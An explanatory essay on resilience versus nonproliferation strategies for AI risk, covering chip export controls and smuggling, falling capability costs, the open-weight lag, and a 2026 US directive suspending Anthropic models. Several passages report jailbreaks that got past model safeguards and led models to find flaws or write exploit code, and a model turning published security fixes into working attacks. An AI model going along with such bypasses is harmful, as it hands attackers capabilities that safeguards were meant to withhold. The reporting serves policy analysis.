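# Resilience versus nonproliferation as strategies for AI risk

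## The two strategies and where they come from

Resilience and nonproliferation are two strategies governments can use to reduce the harm that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might do through misuse or accidents. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities, through policies such as export controls on advanced computer chips, licences for building or distributing certain models, and bans on publishing them. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt to it, and it has to be in place before the harm occurs. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover more easily from a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI. Few people propose using only one of the strategies, but they disagree about which to rely on more and how long restrictions can hold.

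The case for resilience starts from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the diffusion of AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt.

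Slow diffusion does not by itself protect anyone from attackers, because an attacker can do damage with a new model without first reorganising a company around it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge this in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their argument about misuse rests instead on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

### Hosted and open-weight models

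How far a government can restrict a model depends on who holds it. A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers use the model over a network, so the provider can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model.

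Developers of the best closed models combine safety training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of their terms of use. None of these gives reliable assurance once the weights are public, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Publication is also irreversible, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But open weights could advance research on AI risks, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

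### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor took their idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience* (2017), Marchant and Stevens sorted the tools for governing emerging technologies into four types: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution are used before harm occurs. Under risk analysis, a regulator estimates a danger from the available data and reduces it to an acceptable level. Under precaution, the regulator holds the technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability and resilience are used after harm occurs. Under liability, courts make the responsible party pay. Under resilience, people draw on preparations that limit the damage and speed up recovery. Marchant and Stevens also divided the tools by whether they permit or prohibit.

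| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

They illustrate resilience with how many households lose electricity in a severe storm and how fast the local power company restores it. Some of their resilience tools are procedures, such as periodic review of rules, monitoring of products already on the market, and polycentricity, in which several bodies can each act on a problem. Others are resources and devices, including stockpiles, backup systems, and kill switches.

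Marchant and Stevens placed AI under resilience because in 2017 they judged the danger of a hostile superintelligence "diffuse and distant", too remote to justify giving up the technology's benefits. They recommended watching for real harms and building in kill switches. That advice fits hosted models, which the provider can switch off, better than open-weight models, which others can copy and keep running. But they wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so they put the modified flu virus under precaution. An AI model that could help a novice modify a flu virus fits both examples, and much of the argument between resilience and nonproliferation is over whether to treat such a model as they treated AI or as they treated the virus.

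Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly than their source, Marchant and Stevens. Marchant and Stevens leave the prevention of harm mostly to the other tools and use resilience to reduce how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also want resilience to make harm less likely when a shock arrives, such as the sudden release of a powerful open-weight model or the theft of a company's weights. If a hospital has already repaired its software, for example, the shock may do it no harm. Bengio and colleagues take a similarly broad view. For cyberattacks, their examples include multi-factor authentication, which helps resist an attack; isolating infected parts of a network and restoring data from offline backups; and incident reporting, which helps organisations learn for next time. They add that there is little evidence on how well such measures work against AI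 harms in particular.

### The resilience programme

In the policy part of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor group the many resilience proposals for AI into four categories:

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for technical defences and policymaking. This includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
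- Direct measures against harm, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, duties to report adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures that spread AI, and authority over it, more widely. Governments would promote competition, partly through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators where they might have had one.

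Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three categories "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. They are more guarded about the fourth, which would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this fourth category cautiously for now and to prepare to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

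They reject nonproliferation as a general strategy because they think governments could not enforce it for long and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies. They also see nonproliferation as a mindset that extends beyond law. Control over AI can sit with governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy a system, or its users. Someone with a nonproliferation mindset places control as near the top of this list as possible, for example by stopping other developers from adapting a model, while someone with a resilience mindset usually places it as near the bottom as possible.

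### The case for keeping dangerous AI scarce

The fullest statement of the opposing case appeared a month before theirs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a matter of national security, comparable to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Scholars have long compared AI with nuclear weapons, which they see as a useful precedent for a technology that forced states to rethink their strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the main difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology.

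Only one part of *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose countering rival states through deterrence, in which each power can sabotage another's bid for AI dominance, and through economic and military competitiveness. Nonproliferation, which has three pillars, is meant for rogue actors such as terrorists, whom deterrence may not restrain.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also report their location and shut down in an unauthorised country.

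Information security protects model weights and sensitive research. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to keep these secrets from the most capable states without crippling the companies, so they focus on defending against terrorists and insiders. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as matching an expert virologist.

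The third pillar, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, consists largely of safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need could still get access. Governments would run mandatory tests of the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose licensing AI developers, because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies to follow. Instead, they would presume developers partly responsible when misuse of their systems causes significant harm.

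The choice between the two strategies depends on a judgment about the offence–defence balance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but they argue that AI often favours attackers where the stakes are highest. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years because the system cannot stop running or the supplier has gone out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems before an attacker does.

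The two sides are closer on software than these statements suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser can be resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and at real risk. They agree fairly well on which systems are weak, but disagree on whether a government should respond by withholding AI tools or by strengthening those systems.

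### Toner's intermediate position

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, answered Hendrycks and colleagues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only lasting restrictions can manage the danger. She argues that once a frontier model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of reproducing that ability falls rapidly, so a government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people.

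She would settle for limited delay and use the time to prepare. She calls this time the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability is first seen at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. She does not promise that this will be enough, and writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances."

Toner also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want something close to her own position, such as delaying open releases for a year or two. They often worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists. She excludes that danger from her argument because people have long experience adapting to new weapons but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

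### What each would do about a model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies, through a programme named Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as a way to reduce the risks of broad access.

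A government that followed Hendrycks and colleagues would focus on the model and the people who can access it. It would help the company guard the weights, test the safeguards itself, and expect the provider to verify customers before giving them the full capability. It might also extend the proposed rule on virologist models by seeking an agreement that nobody publish the weights of an equivalent system.

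Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to focus on the software that needs repair. They call for AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses, and for extending payments for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. The government would fund this work, build early warning systems and quickly pass information to the people who must act on it. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

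Toner sees the limited release as useful friction whose value depends on what happens in the meantime. She suggests a large programme to educate infrastructure operators about coming threats, incentives to build the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and plans for economy-wide recovery after a major attack. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not a cybersecurity expert.

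The first US response was mild for a nonproliferation measure. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that at the start of June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. While such an order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan thought that voluntary testing could give defenders more time if agencies did it well. Later in June, Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors could draw money and political attention away from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

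### The policymakers' dilemma

Mythos is a tool that people direct, and each of the three positions includes a response to it. The choice becomes harder if AI may one day act beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but they concede that defences suited to one future can worsen the other. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people using it for their own ends, and wide access helps others defend themselves. The same access could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. Restricting powerful AI to a few builders might contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the risks of concentrated power if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension "inescapable" and do not expect a compromise to work.

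Narayanan and Kapoor object to choosing between the strategies by expected value, because they argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. In such a calculation, an outcome with value U and a 10% chance of occurring counts as 0.1 × U, and the government picks the policy with the highest total. Insurers can price car accidents from records of past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of the policies are just as uncertain, including whether a given restriction would raise or lower the risk.

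They propose that governments prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. The first three categories of resilience measure do well by that standard. Nonproliferation does badly, in their view, because of the damage it would do if AI is normal. But their own fourth category also has trouble meeting the standard, since they admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and staying ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for competition policy or the number of regulators, which a later government can revise, but it is much weaker for open model releases, because no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

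## How a dangerous AI capability becomes cheap and widespread

A policy on access to AI can aim at a frontier target, which is whatever the best model can do at the time, or a fixed-capability target, which is a set level of ability that doesn't change as models improve. Toner separates the two because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, while developers spend more and more to train the best model.

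Misuse mostly requires a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but she writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Export controls on chips may therefore limit who trains frontier models, which can take hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

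### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already worked out the economics behind this distinction. They adapted a 2020 analysis by Tucker and colleagues of what happens when AI systems need less data. Their model starts with a developer who spends i dollars on compute, the computing power used for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations, p = f_a(b). Together these give:

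p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each on a constant budget. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The large developer crosses it first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large developer is far ahead. Dangerous capabilities would therefore usually appear first in a few places where a government can look for them.

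Pilz and colleagues mention that some specialised models are cheap from the start, an exception that matters for biology. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same period. If such a tool proved dangerous, there might be no early period when only a few companies could afford to build it.

### How fast the cost falls

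Better algorithms and cheaper hardware both lower the cost of training. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have made computation 11 times cheaper. The two gains multiply because the better algorithm also runs on the cheaper chip, so together they would cut the cost by a factor of 484.

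More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale so they could compare models with no tests in common. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

A simple formula turns a rate like this into a cost:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If a capability costs C0 to reach when it first appears, and that cost falls by a factor of g each year, then reaching it t years later costs C0/g^t. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4, so $100 million is a reasonable value for C0. If g is 6, the cost after three years is $100 million / 6³, or about $460,000.

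The answer is sensitive to g. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a g of about 3.2 for hardware and algorithms combined. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled roughly every two years. Combining that with a sixfold annual gain from algorithms gives a higher g of about 8.5.

| Years since the capability appeared | g = 3.2 (GPT-3 example) | g = 6 (algorithms only) | g = 8.5 (algorithms and hardware) |
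|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31 million | $17 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $9.8 million | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 | $3.1 million | $0.46 million | $0.16 million |

A high starting cost gives only limited protection. If the cost falls sixfold a year, a capability that starts out ten times as expensive would come within a given budget only about 15 months later.

The formula covers only the computation for training, and other obstacles can slow the spread. Training a large model takes skilled engineers, and good data can be scarce in specialised fields. Small groups may also have a lower g than the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When a company withholds such details, outsiders have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or rediscover them. The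 formula also does not give the date when a particular dangerous skill becomes affordable, because test scores tend to rise smoothly while practical abilities can appear abruptly.

The cost of running a model has been falling too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared model prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability on short cyber tasks, cost $0.28. In August 2025, Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less, which is faster than the couple of years Toner gives.

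### Obtaining a capability without paying for the training

The formula assumes that everyone trains a model from scratch, so it overstates the cost for people who can build on someone else's work. One way is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so it can copy some of the ability of even a hosted model. Epoch AI names distillation, along with talent, as a possible way for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the frontier.

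Published weights lower the cost much further. Once a developer has released a model at the dangerous level, others can skip the training and pay only to run it or build on it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both versions use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the initial, most general stage. Other groups could in principle try the same with GLM-5.2's published weights.

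The cheap version may also have weaker protections. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open-weight models.

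### Gains that need no new model

A model can become more capable after its release without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that do not depend on a better base model "non-model gains" and identify three sources of them.

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computation while it works, for example by letting it reason for longer or combine many attempts. With one such technique, a small open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Extra computation can make up for a weaker model only within limits, and it moves some of the cost from training the model to running it.

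Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as software tools, detailed instructions, or setups in which several copies work together. It can also come from fine-tuning a model for a narrow task, which changes the weights. Google DeepMind gave a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger. The resulting system, Big Sleep, was the first AI agent of its type to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Designing a good setup takes expertise, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it at little cost.

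Asset gain comes from resources that few people have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. It affects what a government could do with a model but contributes little to the spread of capabilities among ordinary users.

Non-model gains make a fixed capability harder to contain because a model that seemed safe when its developer published the weights can become dangerous later. Toner writes that one way her own strategy could fail is if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. The adaptation buffer for that capability would then be close to zero.

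### How far open-weight models lag

Few attackers will train their own models, so the spread of a capability depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Researchers estimate this delay by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

In July 2026 AISI put open-weight models' lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks by themselves on simulated computer networks. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its internal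 tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. It compares models using an index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

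*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability and found a shorter lag of about three months. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different abilities. An earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment of its cyber ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Similarly, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed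 by an average of four months on its general index that year, less than its later estimate for cyber.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting from GLM-5.3's release would give roughly four to five months, which is within AISI's range. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights to 93 by December, because a lag measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

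Estimates of the lag also depend on whether developers could have seen the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers tune their models to them. All these methods leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, so someone may have first achieved a capability earlier than the published lag implies.

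In cyber, the best-supported estimate seems to be four to seven months between a closed model's release and an open-weight equivalent. A newer test, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fits this range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI cautions against extending its July results to other capabilities, so those results give little guidance on how long a dangerous biological capability would stay out of open-weight models.

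A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A model six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long at the slower pace and about 2.4 times as long at the faster one.

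### Whether a better model can defend against an older one

If frontier models keep their lead, defenders could use them against attackers who have only older ones. On this view, the frontier is what matters, and the spread of a fixed capability is less worrying. Pilz and colleagues give the idea some support. The performance effect lets large developers stay ahead, and even if their models stopped improving, they could run more copies than an attacker could.

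Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, gave defenders early access to the model. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks relied on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which a better defensive model would not have removed.

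The damage so far has been smaller than some people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, yet there was little public evidence of major harm more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light later that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step of an attack. To use the Firefox flaws, for instance, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. His evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it does not establish that better models protected people, and a few months is a short time to judge.

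Toner accepts that people can use frontier models to defend against older ones "to some extent in some cases". She sees this as one use of the adaptation buffer, alongside measures that need no AI, but doesn't think it justifies making nonproliferation the overall goal.

The idea that a lead in AI protects defenders is weakest in biology, where the defender can have the harder task. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They advise governments to watch for early signs of capabilities that heavily favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting their spread.

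## How access to AI can be restricted, and where restrictions leak

Governments and companies can restrict access to AI at five points: the chips that train and run models, the data centres that house the chips, the weights that developers keep private, the hosted services that customers use, and the publication of weights. Advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of companies, so inspectors can at least count them, whereas anyone can copy published weights.

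### Chips

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on unusually few companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that Nvidia dominates design, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production but depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. The US Commerce Department requires licences to export the most advanced chips to China and some other countries. Chip designers, server makers and distributors must investigate their buyers, and inspectors sometimes visit afterwards to check that the servers are at their declared locations.

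Court records show how smugglers get around these checks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises five US prosecutions of 14 defendants. Prosecutors describe front companies that posed as the final buyer, shipments through Southeast Asian countries to which exports needed no licence at the time, and a warehouse that replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand. In one case, compliance staff at the server maker Super Micro Computer recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. A broker in that case has pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

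To curb smuggling through transit countries, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. Nvidia has built Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

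Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught, so they don't reveal the total leakage, but they do give a sense of scale. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips, as is common, the shipment contained about 17,000 chips. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of chips, but a small group needs far fewer than 17,000 to run an existing model.

### Data centres

A chip licence governs where the hardware goes, but a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country and use it over the internet, which worries US lawmakers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Companies have relied on three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011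 and 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the department authority over remote use.

If the bill passed, data-centre operators would have to identify their customers, and they would face the same problem as chip sellers, because a front company can rent a server as easily as it can buy one. But an operator keeps the hardware, so it can cut off a customer it later suspects, whereas a chip seller has little control over a machine that has already crossed a border.

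### Weights that companies keep private

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of certain closed models under export control. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the Trump administration did not enforce it. Protecting these weights now depends mainly on the companies' own security.

The weights of a large model are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A thief or a disloyal employee needs to take them only once, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Sharing weights with a trusted group carries a similar risk. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

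### Hosted access

The provider of a hosted model enforces the restrictions on its use. Anthropic uses safety training and classifiers, and it also studies patterns of misuse. For one 2026 model, it began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

One of the main ways people get past these controls is a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. To allow for mistakes, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so stronger protection means more refusals for ordinary programmers.

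Another way around restrictions is to open accounts under false pretences. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded in October by preventing users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

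### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a hosted model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

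On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

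The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Press reports at the time described a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

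Anthropic argued that the marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow, was very small. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The order covered neither of those two models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it because Anthropic named the models.

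#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person. The letter also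 treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the department's earlier opinions. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Some observers suspected the administration had other motives for the order. It had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

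#### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard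 Lutnick listed similar conditions, including reports of malicious activity and help in developing standards, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The episode shows how quickly and crudely a government can withdraw a hosted model. An order about foreigners also cut off Americans, including people using Mythos 5 to defend critical software, and the eventual technical fix addressed a single jailbreak. Anthropic does not think any provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, almost any hosted model could be recalled at any time.

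Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Its four criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

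### The debate over open weights

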